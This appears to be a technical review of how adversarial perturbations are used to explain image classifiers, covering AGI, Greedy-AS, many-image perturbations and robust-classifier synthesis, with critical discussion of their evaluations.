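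The theory behind the path is weaker. Pan and colleagues argue that following the gradient in the image corresponds to the shortest, straight path in the features computed by the network's last hidden layer. That isn't generally true, because the earlier layers can bend and stretch the path. Their program also uses gradient signs, which give another path. They justify adding the maps for different false classes by noting that the class probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. This is exact at any single image, but each false class has its own path, and Pan and colleagues assume that the equivalence extends to whole paths.

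The AGI evaluation used 1,000 ImageNet images and two networks. The insertion score measures how well the model's output for the class recovers as pixels are added to a blank image, from the highest-ranked down, so higher is better. The deletion score measures that output as pixels are removed from the full image in the same order, so lower is better. The number after AGI is the number of false classes, sampled at random from 999.

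| | InceptionV3, insertion | InceptionV3, deletion | ResNet152, insertion | ResNet152, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| AGI-1 | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI-20 | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

AGI with 20 classes had the best insertion scores and the worst deletion scores. Pan and colleagues discount the deletion scores because very low ones can come from adversarial effects, where removing a few scattered pixels may disrupt a network's prediction even if those pixels contain nothing meaningful. This caution is reasonable, but it makes the case for AGI depend on the insertion scores, where its lead over the plain gradient was clear on ResNet152 but small on InceptionV3. Five false classes were enough to give AGI a lead on ResNet152, but ten were not enough on InceptionV3.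 The insertion test also starts from a blank image, which is the kind of arbitrary reference AGI was meant to avoid.

AGI's maps for single false classes may be more useful than their sum. For a photograph of a koala, the map against "toilet tissue" highlighted only the animal, while the map against "polecat" also highlighted part of the tree trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because polecats don't live in trees. That is a guess, but the map does support the claim that the trunk helped separate the two classes along that path. In an illustrated sanity check, the map changed substantially when they randomised the network's weights or the label, so it wasn't just reflecting edges in the photograph.

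Later papers mostly disagree about which attack to use. *MFABA* (2023) offers a faster calculation and proves two formal properties, though its experiments cover only conventional image data. According to *ABE* (2025), AGI explores too little because it uses only targeted attacks, and MFABA is limited by its basic iterative attack. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) objects that AGI's path may cross many class boundaries irrelevant to the explanation. Its own method controls whether the attack changes low frequencies (broad areas of shading) or high ones (fine texture). Each of these choices can produce a different map of the same prediction, so an analyst who uses an adversarial example as the reference still has to choose an attack. This makes it hard to accept the argument in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) that an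 adversarial example is a well-defined reference for a given model and removes the ambiguity of choosing one.

### Confining the attack to chosen pixels

Another approach reverses the order. It chooses a set of pixels first, allows the attack to change only those, and measures how large a change it needs. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, define this for a set S as

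ε*(S) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ = 0 outside S,

where f gives the predicted class. They estimate it with PGD under an l2 norm, searching over budgets. The projection has one extra operation, which resets every pixel outside S to its original value after each step. PGD may miss the smallest successful perturbation, so the estimate can be too high but never too low.

An attack confined to the pixels in a good explanation should succeed with a small change, and an attack confined to all the other pixels should need a large one. Consider a linear model with weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) whose prediction changes when the score falls by 0.1. The smallest l2 change that achieves this is 0.1 divided by the l2 norm of the weights on the pixels the attack can alter. That is 0.18 with all three pixels, 0.20 with pixel 1 alone, and 0.45 with pixels 2 and 3, so pixel 1 easily meets both conditions.

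AXAI's re-attack experiment runs a version of this test in reverse, fixing the attack and measuring accuracy. The important difference is that Hsieh and colleagues compare pixel sets from many explanation methods, including a random ranking.

Greedy-AS searches directly for the best set of pixels. Adding one pixel at a time works poorly because some pixels may be effective only in combination. Greedy-AS therefore tests many random combinations and uses a regression to estimate each pixel's average contribution. It adds the best 5% of pixels to the set and repeats. Each regression uses 5,000 combinations, and each combination requires a 100-step PGD attack, so Greedy-AS needs far more computation than AXAI.

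The results below are averages over 100 images. They summarise the required change over sets containing 5% to 45% of the pixels, and the units can't be compared between datasets.

| Pixels ranked by | MNIST, attack inside the set (lower is better) | MNIST, attack outside it (higher is better) | ImageNet, inside | ImageNet, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 98.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| Plain gradient | 91.7 | 88.0 | 45.5 | 27.1 |
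| SHAP | 101.5 | 75.5 | 60.0 | 18.3 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 176.6 | 78.6 | 158.0 | 21.6 |
| Random order | 193.8 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 18.0 |

Greedy-AS came first on every measure, which Hsieh and colleagues admit is unsurprising, since they designed it to optimise these measures. Its lead over the plain gradient for attacks inside the set on ImageNet wasn't statistically significant. Hsieh and colleagues suspect the gradient did well because it needs no reference image. A simpler reason is that in a linear model, the best set under either test contains the features with the largest absolute weights, and the gradient ranks features by those weights. As a more independent check, they used insertion and deletion with random replacement values. On ImageNet, Greedy-AS clearly won on insertion (183.7 against 150.8 for the next best method), but SHAP won on deletion. They attribute SHAP's win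 to adversarial artefacts, much as Pan and colleagues did with their unfavourable scores.

An attack confined to random pixels needed a change 2.3 times as large as one confined to the Greedy-AS pixels on MNIST, but only about 1.3 times as large on ImageNet. An ImageNet network has so many exploitable pixels that their location matters much less than it does on MNIST.

The "meaningful perturbation" method looks for the part of an image whose removal most affects the output, which is close to what most people mean by an important region. On ImageNet, however, attacks confined to the pixels it selected needed much larger changes than attacks confined to random pixels. The method did beat the random ranking when the attack had to stay outside the selected pixels. Removing a region can therefore strongly affect the output even if the region is a poor place for a small attack. Calling strongly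 attacked pixels important could refer to the effect of removing them or of changing them slightly, so the claim needs to specify which.

Small attacks do have an advantage over removal. Blacking out pixels can't reveal the importance of pixels that are already black, so a removal test may miss a dark dog. Greedy-AS can highlight empty areas where a new stroke would change the network's answer. When Hsieh and colleagues asked why a network had read a digit as 7 and not 9, Greedy-AS highlighted the upper left, where extra white pixels would close the loop of a 9. When they asked why not 2, it highlighted the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would form the base.

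*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects that tests of this kind can't guarantee that the altered images resemble the model's training data. A small budget reduces the problem because the picture still looks natural, but the added pattern may be one that no photograph contains. Although the network does react to that pattern, the reaction may have played no part in classifying the original image. Finding out requires a model for which the experimenter already knows which pixels matter.

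## The view that accumulated perturbations show an ordinary network's class features

AXAI, AGI and Greedy-AS explain one photograph at a time, which may not show what a network has learned about a class. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) argued in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* that a perturbation fitted to one photograph looks like noise because it mostly reflects that photograph, and that a perturbation which has to work on many photographs reflects the network. They computed perturbations over many photographs and found that these contained recognisable parts of the target class, even though the networks were standard ones without adversarial training. Akhtar and colleagues extended the method in 2021 and also introduced a new attack for fooling networks. In *Rethinking interpretation*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) presented a revised version of the method as a new kind of saliency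 map.

### Why many images should help

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) had already shown that a single, barely visible perturbation can make a network misclassify most natural images. According to Jalwana and colleagues, these universal perturbations have more regular patterns than perturbations for single images, but still don't look like objects. They argue that this is because any wrong class counts as success, so the attack sends images to random classes, whereas a targeted attack has to produce the features of one class. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports that untargeted universal perturbations generally send most images to one common class. This makes the explanation doubtful, but choosing a target still lets the analyst know which class the pattern should show.

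Using many images might work because averaging shrinks the parts of the gradients that differ between images, although Jalwana and colleagues don't put it this way. Suppose the gradient towards "nail" for each photograph is the sum of a part common to all photographs and a part peculiar to that one, and that the peculiar parts are ten times as large as the common part and unrelated to each other. In a single gradient, the peculiar part hides the common one. In an average over n gradients, the common part keeps its size while the peculiar parts shrink by a factor of √n. Over 256 photographs, the common part is 1.6 times as large as what remains of the peculiar parts.

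The common part depends on the photographs as well as the network, because it includes the network's reaction to anything the photographs share. For example, Jalwana and colleagues covered the same region of every photograph with a uniform patch of 64 by 64 pixels in the average colour, so that the gradients would agree more there. With "centipede" as the target, centipede-like patterns then appeared on or near the patch. They conclude that the network associates similar features with the class wherever those features appear. The experiment also shows that a pattern's position in the map depends on which photographs the analyst uses, so the position can't show which part of an image the network associates with centipedes.

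### The algorithm

The 2020 algorithm needs a target class, a pool of 256 random photographs and one further photograph, called the seed, which takes part in every step. None of the photographs in the published examples belongs to the target class, so the method can't simply copy its shapes from them. The perturbation p starts at zero. Each iteration then has five parts:

1. The program draws 31 photographs from the pool and adds the seed. It subtracts the current perturbation from each of them and clips the results to valid pixel values.
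2. It computes the gradient of the target-class loss for all 32 images and combines them into one gradient, g = ½ ∇L(seed) + ½ ξ × (the average of ∇L over the other 31). The factor ξ is the length of the seed's gradient divided by the average length of the others, which stops images with large gradients from taking over.
3. It turns g into a proposed step by the same Adam-style ratio of running averages as in the 2021 version, with the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999 and a correction for the early iterations.
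4. It tries the step forwards and backwards, dividing it by its largest entry for this trial, and chooses the direction that gives the target class a higher average probability.
5. It adds the step to p in the chosen direction and projects p back into the budget.

The run ends when the average probability of the target class reaches a threshold, γ = 0.8.

The method also tries the reverse direction because even a small step along the gradient can be harmful. Each gradient comes from a small random batch, and the running averages still contain gradients from earlier batches. Jalwana and colleagues also wanted the reversals to make the patterns more varied.

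With η as the budget, the two projection formulas are

l2: p ← p × min(1, η / ‖p‖₂)

l-infinity: pᵢ ← sign(pᵢ) × min(|pᵢ|, η), for each pixel value i.

With a budget of 10, the l2 projection shrinks every entry of the perturbation (12, −5, 3) by a quarter, giving about (9.0, −3.7, 2.2). The l-infinity projection reduces only the first entry, giving (10, −5, 3).

The 2020 and 2023 versions use the l2 projection. The 2021 article gives both the l2 and l-infinity formulas for its fooling attack, but its main text describes the bound on the explanation version only as a p-norm ball. Anyone repeating the work needs to know which norm applies to the stated budget of 10. As an l2 length on pixel values from 0 to 1, it allows an average change of about 2.6% of the brightness range in a 224-by-224 colour image. As an l-infinity bound on the 0–255 scale, it would let every value change by up to about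 4%. The 2020 pseudocode divides the step by its largest entry only when testing the two directions, while the 2021 fooling algorithm does so in the update itself.

The seed's large weight is hard to reconcile with the purpose of using many images, which is to remove the influence of any single image. The seed has as much weight as the other 31 photographs in the batch together, and their gradients partly cancel when the program averages them. If those gradients were unrelated, their average would be only about 18% as long as a typical gradient, and the seed would contribute more than five times as much to the step as all the others combined. Jalwana and colleagues include the seed because changing it gives different pictures of the same class, which they take as a sign that the network has learned the general meaning of the class. But some of this variety may just be the influence of the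 seed.

### Does repeated projection strengthen the patterns?

The claim that repeated projection amplifies class patterns goes back to the 2020 paper, and Akhtar and Jalwana explain it most fully. They argue that without a bound, the algorithm could reach its goal by increasing only a few very influential pixel values, which would not produce an interesting picture. In their account, a bound on the total length makes the values act jointly, and meaningful shapes emerge.

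This claim would be easier to accept for an l-infinity bound, which stops a value from growing once it reaches the limit. The l2 projection leaves the ratios between the perturbation's pixel values unchanged, so a pixel that dominates before the projection still dominates afterwards. In a linear model, plain gradient steps produce a perturbation proportional to the weights, with or without an l2 projection. Any help from the projection must therefore come from how a real network's gradient changes as the image changes.

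Repeated l2 projection also gradually reduces the contribution of earlier steps to the perturbation. If each projection shrinks the perturbation by 5%, a pixel value that receives a push of 1 in the same direction at every step settles at 19. A value that receives pushes of 1 in random directions ends up about 3 away from zero, so the consistent value is about 6 times larger. Adding up 300 steps without projection would give about 300 for the consistent value and 17 for the random one, a factor of more than 17. In this simplified case, accumulating the steps separates the pattern from the noise, and projection weakens that separation rather than amplifying it.

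The projection could still help by keeping the perturbed images close to real photographs. If the perturbation grew without limit, the network would soon assign every image to the target class with near certainty, and later gradients would contain little new information. This is plausible, but the 2021 article provides some evidence that class features don't depend on a bound. When Akhtar and colleagues ran their fooling attack without projection until it fooled the network on every test image, features of the target class appeared repeatedly across the perturbation. The comparison isn't exact because that attack used photographs of a single class. An exact comparison would run the explanation algorithm on the same photographs with and without the projection.

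It is also unclear how much the 2020 algorithm accumulates, because its pseudocode has no step size. With these running averages, each entry of the proposed step would typically have a magnitude of about 0.23 if the gradients were pure noise, and closer to 1 if they were consistent. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the step would then have a length of at least 89, while the perturbation is limited to a length of 10. Each projection would shrink the earlier perturbation to about a tenth of its size, so the map would mainly show the last ten or so gradients that the running average still contains. Jalwana and colleagues' pictures become clearer over many iterations, so their program probably took smaller steps than the pseudocode implies.

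### Refinement with the network's own response

The perturbation from this algorithm spreads over the whole image. To get cleaner shapes, Jalwana and colleagues feed the perturbation itself into the network's convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns before the final layers choose a class. The output is a stack of small grids, one for each type of pattern. They average these into a single grid and find a threshold with Otsu's method, a standard way of splitting brightness values into two groups. Cells above the threshold become 5 and the others become 0. They then enlarge this grid to the size of the image and multiply the perturbation by it, which keeps only the regions where the network responded strongly.

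This has a large effect when combined with the projection. Suppose one region of the perturbation has an l2 length of 6 and the rest has a length of 8, which together use up the budget of 10. If the mask selects the first region, its length becomes 30 and the rest becomes zero. Ignoring clipping and the next step, the following projection reduces 30 to 10. The first region's share of the squared budget therefore rises from 36% to 100%. The other regions can grow again from zero over the next iterations.

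For VGG-16, the program ran until the average target probability reached 0.8 and then applied the mask. It then returned to the main algorithm, applying the mask again every 50 iterations, up to 300. The resulting maps contained clear shapes that people could connect with the target classes. Maps made with different seeds differed but still showed features of the class. Similar patterns appeared for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, each tested on the same two randomly chosen classes. Other networks also assigned the maps to the intended classes with high confidence. Jalwana and colleagues suggest that someone with an unlabelled network could use such maps to work out what each output stands for.

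The claim that this refinement needs no outside assumptions is only partly right. The mask does come from the network's activations, but the procedure assumes that class features form compact regions and that a strong average response marks them. The average covers all the network's pattern detectors, including those that matter only for other classes, so it could select any strongly structured patch, even one unrelated to nails. VGG-16's final grid is usually only 7 by 7, so each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels. The mask might make a class that the network recognises mainly by an even texture, such as gravel, appear as a few blobs. The rough outline of a shape in a refined map may therefore come from the mask, although the detail inside it comes from the gradients.

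### The 2023 version

Akhtar and Jalwana dropped the seed photograph and replaced the hard mask with a softer penalty. They rescale the network's response to run from 0 to 1 and penalise the perturbation more heavily where the response is weak, while continuing to lower the target-class loss. They don't set these areas to zero directly. The main changes are:

| | Jalwana and colleagues (2020) | Akhtar and colleagues (2021) | Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) |
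|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | l2, η = 10 | p-norm ball, η = 10 | l2, η = 30 |
| Fixed photograph | Seed with half the weight | Seed | None; starts from a black image |
| Main algorithm | Until average probability is 0.8, then 300 iterations | Same | Two rounds of 650 iterations |
| Refinement | Hard mask every 50 iterations | Same | 150 iterations with a penalty, twice |

Each step in the 2023 version uses 128 photographs. One map took about 19 minutes for VGG-16 and 14 minutes for ResNet-50 on a high-end graphics card. Most methods explain a single photograph in a few seconds.

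Akhtar and Jalwana also offer a more formal argument against maps for single images. They treat a network as a collection of simpler functions, each of which handles its own group of similar images. Different functions would handle a photograph of a panda on a chair and one of a queen on a throne, but if the two figures have similar silhouettes, a saliency method may highlight almost the same pixels in both. They call this weak dependence on the model. They then introduce a "canonical classifier", which gives an image's known label a probability close to 1. A saliency method is meant to find the pixels that support a given label, and the ideal result would outline the labelled object. They argue that a method close to this ideal may describe the canonical classifier rather than the network under study.

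Both maps in the panda example could be correct if the network uses the whole figure in each case, so the example doesn't show that the maps depend too little on the network. Testing for that means keeping the photograph the same and changing the network. The check on AGI did this by randomising the weights, which substantially changed the map.

The argument about the canonical classifier is better. People who judge a saliency map by how neatly it outlines the object may be rating it highly for showing what a perfect classifier would use. The same problem applies to pictures of a class. A perfect castle classifier would presumably produce an excellent picture of a castle, so a convincing picture doesn't show that VGG-16 recognises castles that way. Removing the photograph from the explanation doesn't solve this problem, because the viewer still judges the map by what a castle looks like.

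Apart from a test on networks with planted backdoors, Akhtar and Jalwana's numerical evidence is a "model score", which they adapted from a measure of image generators. The score is high when a network confidently assigns the maps to their intended classes. They made ten maps for each of ten classes, so the score can range from 0.1 to 1.

| Maps made from | Score on VGG-16 | Score on ResNet-50 | Score on DenseNet-121 |
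|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The two scores of 0.99 provide little evidence, because the algorithm had optimised those maps for the same network that then classified them. The scores on other networks are more informative, but Akhtar and Jalwana simplified the task by limiting each network to the ten chosen classes instead of the 1,000 it normally distinguishes. The scores also do not measure whether people can recognise anything in the maps.

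### What single-image perturbations contain

Other groups had similar ideas at about the same time. *Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) also computes a single targeted perturbation over many images to extract information about the class. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared the network's outputs for images and perturbations and concluded that a universal perturbation contains the dominant features, while the images behave like noise in comparison. They also made targeted universal perturbations without the network's original training data, which supports the idea that the class information comes mainly from the network.

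Park and colleagues provide the best independent test. They used ordinary PGD, with no seed or mask, on a standard ResNet-18 that distinguished ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as birds, felines and trucks. With an l2 bound of 6, the perturbations computed over many images contained dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and the outlines of vehicles, whereas perturbations for single images were unreadable. The patterns also appeared under an l-infinity bound of 8/255, although the areas around them were much busier. Recognisable patterns can therefore appear without the mask or Jalwana and colleagues' other additions.

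Park and colleagues also tested whether the readable parts affected the network. They cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from each perturbation and tested each patch on its own. The patches that most often produced the target class were also the easiest to recognise, even after the researchers scaled all the l2 patches to the same length. Under l-infinity, blanking out the weak patches or replacing them with copies of the strongest ones made the whole perturbation less successful, so the weak patches evidently contributed in combination with the rest. A refinement mask may delete such areas, leaving a cleaner picture of only part of what affected the network.

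The universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when Park and colleagues shifted them across the image. The success rate of single-image perturbations fell to 10%, the level expected by chance, after a shift of more than eight pixels. This fits the claim that a single-image perturbation depends closely on the details of the image it was made for.

It doesn't follow that such a perturbation contains little about the class. Park and colleagues adapted an experiment by Ilyas and co-authors in which a new network learns from perturbed photographs labelled with the attack's target. Since the original content no longer matches the label, the network has to learn the classes from the perturbations. They varied the number of photographs behind each perturbation and measured the new network's accuracy on unperturbed photographs:

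| Photographs per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unperturbed photographs | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy fell as the number of photographs increased, while the patterns became easier to read, with clear shapes appearing only from about 64 photographs. A new network therefore learned much more about the classes from the unreadable perturbations than from the readable ones. This is a serious problem for the claim that a single-image perturbation reflects only the peculiarities of one image. The new network trained on thousands of these perturbations and may well have learned by averaging out their peculiarities, as a defender of the claim could reply, but each one would still have to contain some class information. Averaging also doesn't explain why the network learned so much less from the readable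 perturbations.

The drop probably occurs because a perturbation that must work on any photograph can use only patterns that are effective against any background, and loses those that depend on the existing content. The readable map would then show a real but small part of what the network has learned about the class. Two simpler explanations don't seem to account for the drop. The first is that several photographs have to share the same budget, but halving the budget for single-image perturbations left the accuracy at 76.6%, well above the 57.1% for perturbations shared by two photographs. The second is that a new network gets less varied training data when many images share a perturbation, but Park and colleagues found only a slight improvement when they increased the number of different universal perturbations.

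Readable patterns can also come from a single photograph. Park and colleagues computed a perturbation over many altered versions of one photograph and got similar, fainter patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the perturbations that different networks produce for the same image. The noise differs from one network to the next, so averaging reduces it and combines incomplete parts of the same features. The averaged perturbations still fooled networks at a high rate. A pattern seems to become readable when it has to survive some kind of variation, whether in the photographs, their position and colour, or the networks. Averaging over networks shows what they have in common, so it is less useful for understanding one of them.

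Park and colleagues' results also weaken the evidence from other networks. When they added perturbations to photographs and tested them on different networks, the noise-like single-image perturbations produced the target class more often than the universal ones did. Akhtar and Jalwana's test differed slightly because they showed the networks the map alone, but recognition by another network is still poor evidence that a map contains features people would recognise.

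### Choosing by eye

Whether the features are recognisable is a matter of judgement, and the analysts make many of their choices while looking at the pictures. Jalwana and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 because it made the final patterns visually clear, and mostly showed VGG-16 because its patterns stayed clearest when the images were resized. They describe their examples as representative. Park and colleagues show all ten of their broad groups, but for a network trained on the full set of ImageNet classes, they selected the classes with the most striking perturbations. On CIFAR10, the optimisation sometimes failed for birds and cats, producing maps with no recognisable content.

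These papers also show the maps beside their class names, and readers can find a nail in a pattern much more easily after reading the word "nail". A better test would show people unlabeled maps for every class, not just the successful ones, and ask them to choose each map's class from a list. Maps from an untrained network, processed with the same mask, would show how much structure the procedure creates by itself.

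The variety of the maps is another matter of judgement. Jalwana and colleagues consider their maps diverse, but Park and colleagues found that different starting points gave similar pictures. Even a penalty designed to increase variety mostly rearranged the same features. Park and colleagues got more distinct pictures when they trained a network on finer categories and targeted kinds of bird separately. One class gave the outline of a chicken, and another gave the neck of an ostrich. If the network has only one "bird" output, a map for that output may show only the most effective kind of bird.

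### An older way of drawing a class

Researchers were already making pictures of what a network associates with a class before they used attacks for this purpose. In activation maximisation, they change a whole image x to raise the score s of a class c, usually with a penalty R for unwanted image properties:

maximise s_c(x) − λR(x),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The many-image method instead solves

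maximise the average of log p(c | x + δ) over many photographs x, with ‖δ‖ ≤ η.

If every photograph were the same plain grey image, the second problem would amount to activation maximisation with a limit on contrast. The 2023 paper is even closer to activation maximisation, since its stated objective is to maximise the probability that the network assigns the class to the visualisation itself.

Yosinski and co-authors had earlier added penalties to get clearer pictures, and Akhtar and colleagues say that their own pictures are clearer without such a penalty. But limiting the l2 length of a perturbation has much the same effect as penalising it, and the mask also steers the result towards compact shapes. The real difference is that Akhtar and colleagues use photographs, so a pattern has to raise the target class's score when other objects are already present, which is harder than raising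 it on an empty background.

The method still tests only what can raise the network's output for a class. A repeated outline of a nail's head may raise the "nail" output effectively even if the network usually recognises nails by the wood around them. Leaving nail photographs out of the pool rules out copying, but the method then never tests how the network recognises a real nail.

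## The view that only robust models give readable perturbations

Jalwana and colleagues needed hundreds of photographs and a mask to produce a perturbation that looked like a nail from a standard network, but with a robust network, plain PGD on a single image can produce recognisable objects. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) attacked adversarially trained networks, allowing perturbations far larger than needed to change the prediction, and the resulting images looked like realistic examples of the wrong class. The same attack on a standard network produces something closer to noise. Some researchers concluded that only the perturbations of robust networks are worth reading, and that an analyst who wants this kind of explanation must first train a robust network.

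Tsipras and colleagues reason that people don't react to tiny pixel changes, so a network that has learned to ignore them will rely on features closer to the ones people use. They found that even the plain gradient of such a network, without any attack, matches the object in the photograph better than a standard network's does. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses the same property to steer an image generator.

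### Drawing with a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, showed that the effect is strong enough to make pictures almost from scratch. They trained one robust network per dataset and drew class y by solving

x = argmin L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε.

This is targeted PGD with an l2 bound, and the output is the whole changed image x. The starting image x₀ is a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of class y. The published samples are also a random selection, so they don't have the selection problem of the class pictures from standard networks.

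The robust classifier's ImageNet pictures scored 259 on the Inception Score, which is high when another network classifies a varied set of images confidently. BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, scored 233. The robust classifier did worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and should be low. It scored 36.0, and BigGAN scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by the fact that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often affect other networks too. The Inception Score rises with a network's confidence, whatever the cause, so the high score is weak evidence that the pictures contain features a person would recognise.

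The starting images may also account for some of the readability. An image drawn from the distribution for "white shark" probably already has the blue tones of a typical shark photograph. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis started instead from random noise with no class information, and their robust network still produced beetle horns and wing stripes.

Santurkar and colleagues used the same procedure to fill in missing parts of photographs, turn sketches into animals and give horses zebra stripes. For the stripes, they used a network that distinguished only horses from zebras and was robust under l2. The method didn't work well with networks that were robust under l-infinity, which they attributed to those networks relying on backgrounds instead of animals. This reliance is a problem for image editing, but discovering it is useful to someone trying to find out what the network had learned.

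Akhtar and colleagues later repeated the image generation with their many-image method, using the same robust network and the same budget. Over 1,000 images, the network's average confidence in the target class was 0.793 for their images and 0.712 for those of Santurkar and colleagues. The difference is too large to be chance. But both methods maximise this confidence, so the comparison mostly shows which one does so better. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to the explanatory character of their perturbations, although a better step rule could have had the same effect.

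Their test on missing regions is more informative because it compares the result with the original photograph. On another 1,000 images, their method raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 20.1 to 22.3 decibels. LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference, hardly changed (0.191 against 0.188, where lower is better).

### A fixed amount of change

In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) used the effect to explain individual predictions. They made their networks robust by combining adversarial training with a penalty on large input gradients.

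An ordinary attack looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction. Woods and colleagues found that most of these changes were still nearly invisible on their most robust network. The boundary between similar classes, such as cars and trucks, may stay close to the image however well the network learns to recognise both. Woods and colleagues therefore fixed the size of the change and looked for the one with the greatest effect on a chosen class.

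They call the fixed size ρ an amount of "perceptual difference". It is the root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel value, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 turns a black image white. This equals the l2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, so ρ does not measure how noticeable the change is to people.

The program alternates between two kinds of step:

1. While the perturbation's size is at most ρ, the program follows the gradient that raises the chosen class's probability.
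2. When the size exceeds ρ, it ignores the class and shrinks the perturbation until it is back within the limit.

Strict l2 projection also shrinks every entry by the same factor, but it removes the whole excess at once. If ρ is 0.075 and the perturbation has reached 0.080, projection multiplies it by 0.9375 to return it to 0.075. With the learning rate that Woods and colleagues give for the attack version of their algorithm, and ignoring momentum, each shrinking step removes only 2% of the perturbation's size. It takes four steps to fall below the limit, from 0.080 to 0.074. The class steps then resume, so the perturbation keeps crossing this soft limit.

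The attack version also returns the smallest perturbation that succeeds. If the explanation version keeps this rule, it returns the perturbation that exceeds ρ by the least, even if another of nearly the same size raises the class's probability more. Anyone repeating the method should probably choose the perturbation close to ρ that raises the class's probability most.

### The sandwich and the doughnut

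A positive explanation raises the probability of a chosen class, and a negative one lowers it. Woods and colleagues made five explanations for a photograph of a sandwich, all with ρ = 0.075:

| Class | Direction | What changed in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | Positive | A hole appeared along a wrinkle in the bun |
| Doughnut | Negative | The sandwich lost its round shape |
| Sandwich | Positive | Fillings like peppers or tomatoes became visible, with a hint of lettuce |
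| Sandwich | Negative | The bun became smoother and rounder |
| Horse | Positive | Legs appeared, and a textured area became something like a saddle |

Removing the round shape lowered the doughnut score, and making the bun rounder lowered the sandwich score, so roundness probably counts as evidence for a doughnut and against a sandwich. One map alone would have been much weaker evidence for this.

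A positive explanation shows what would raise a class's score, whether or not it is already in the photograph. The method drew legs for "horse" even though nothing in the photograph resembles one. Similarly, visible fillings would have made the network more confident in the correct class, "sandwich", but they can't be the reason it recognised a sandwich whose fillings were hidden. The negative explanation comes closer to showing the reason, since it has to weaken evidence that is already in the picture.

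In positive explanations, Woods and colleagues treat features that the perturbation keeps or strengthens as evidence for the class, and features that it removes as evidence against it. In one small photograph that their network correctly classified as a cat, the perturbation towards "cat" darkened the animal's body and almost erased its face. They concluded that the face had counted against "cat", perhaps because it was too small for the network to recognise. They could easily have tested this surprising claim by covering the face in the original photograph and checking whether the cat score rose, but they don't report such a test.

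They also compare how much the same amount of change raises the probabilities of different classes. In the cat photograph, it raised "cat" to 0.31 and "truck" to 0.57, even though the network had originally preferred "cat". They infer that the image lies closer to a large region of truck images than to a large region of cat images. A map without the probabilities would not show this.

### Three explanations of a chest X-ray

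Woods and colleagues begin their argument against other explanation methods with a dataset of 247 chest X-rays. Of these, 154 have a marked lung nodule, a small round shadow that can be a tumour. They trained an ordinary network that found 66% of the nodules when allowed up to five candidate points per X-ray.

Woods and colleagues compared three explanations for one X-ray. LIME selected segments that made no intuitive sense to them. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from gradients in one of the network's later layers, highlighted the high-contrast border of the nodule, which seems a sensible place to look. The third explanation, an imperceptible adversarial perturbation, completely changed the network's output, but its strongest changes didn't line up with either map. Woods and colleagues argue that an attack should mainly change the regions that matter, so LIME and Grad-CAM had probably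 failed to identify them.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the disagreement. An attack changes the pixels the output is most sensitive to, and Hsieh and colleagues showed that these can differ from the pixels whose removal matters most. The network was also a standard one. If perturbations for standard networks are unreliable explanations, as the robust-only view holds, it is odd to judge LIME and Grad-CAM by them.

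When Woods and colleagues used an early version of their robust training, the perturbations became more concentrated and could visibly strengthen the nodule. They don't show LIME or Grad-CAM for that network, so it isn't clear whether the three methods would still have disagreed. Their comparison on the robust CIFAR10 network is fairer. Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the same area for "cat" as for "truck", but the perturbations for the two classes looked very different. The perturbations clearly contained more information about how the classes differed, though it is harder to say what that information means.

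### Explaining a prediction or drawing a class

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis's small perturbation budget keeps the original photograph recognisable, while their large one allows changes big enough to depict a class. Converting these and the other groups' budgets to root-mean-square (RMS) change makes them comparable, assuming colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Use | l2 budget | RMS change |
|---|---|---|
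| Explaining an error (Roberts and Tsiligkaridis) | 12 | 0.031 |
| Filling in a missing region (Akhtar and colleagues) | 21 | 0.054 |
| Explaining the sandwich (Woods and colleagues) | – | 0.075 |
| Drawing a class on noise (Roberts and Tsiligkaridis) | 35 | 0.090 |
| Drawing a class (Akhtar and colleagues) | 40 | 0.103 |
| Turning a sketch into a picture (Akhtar and colleagues) | 60 | 0.155 |

The sandwich explanations used a perturbation budget closer to those used for drawing a class than to the one used for explaining an error. This may be why the horse's legs could appear.

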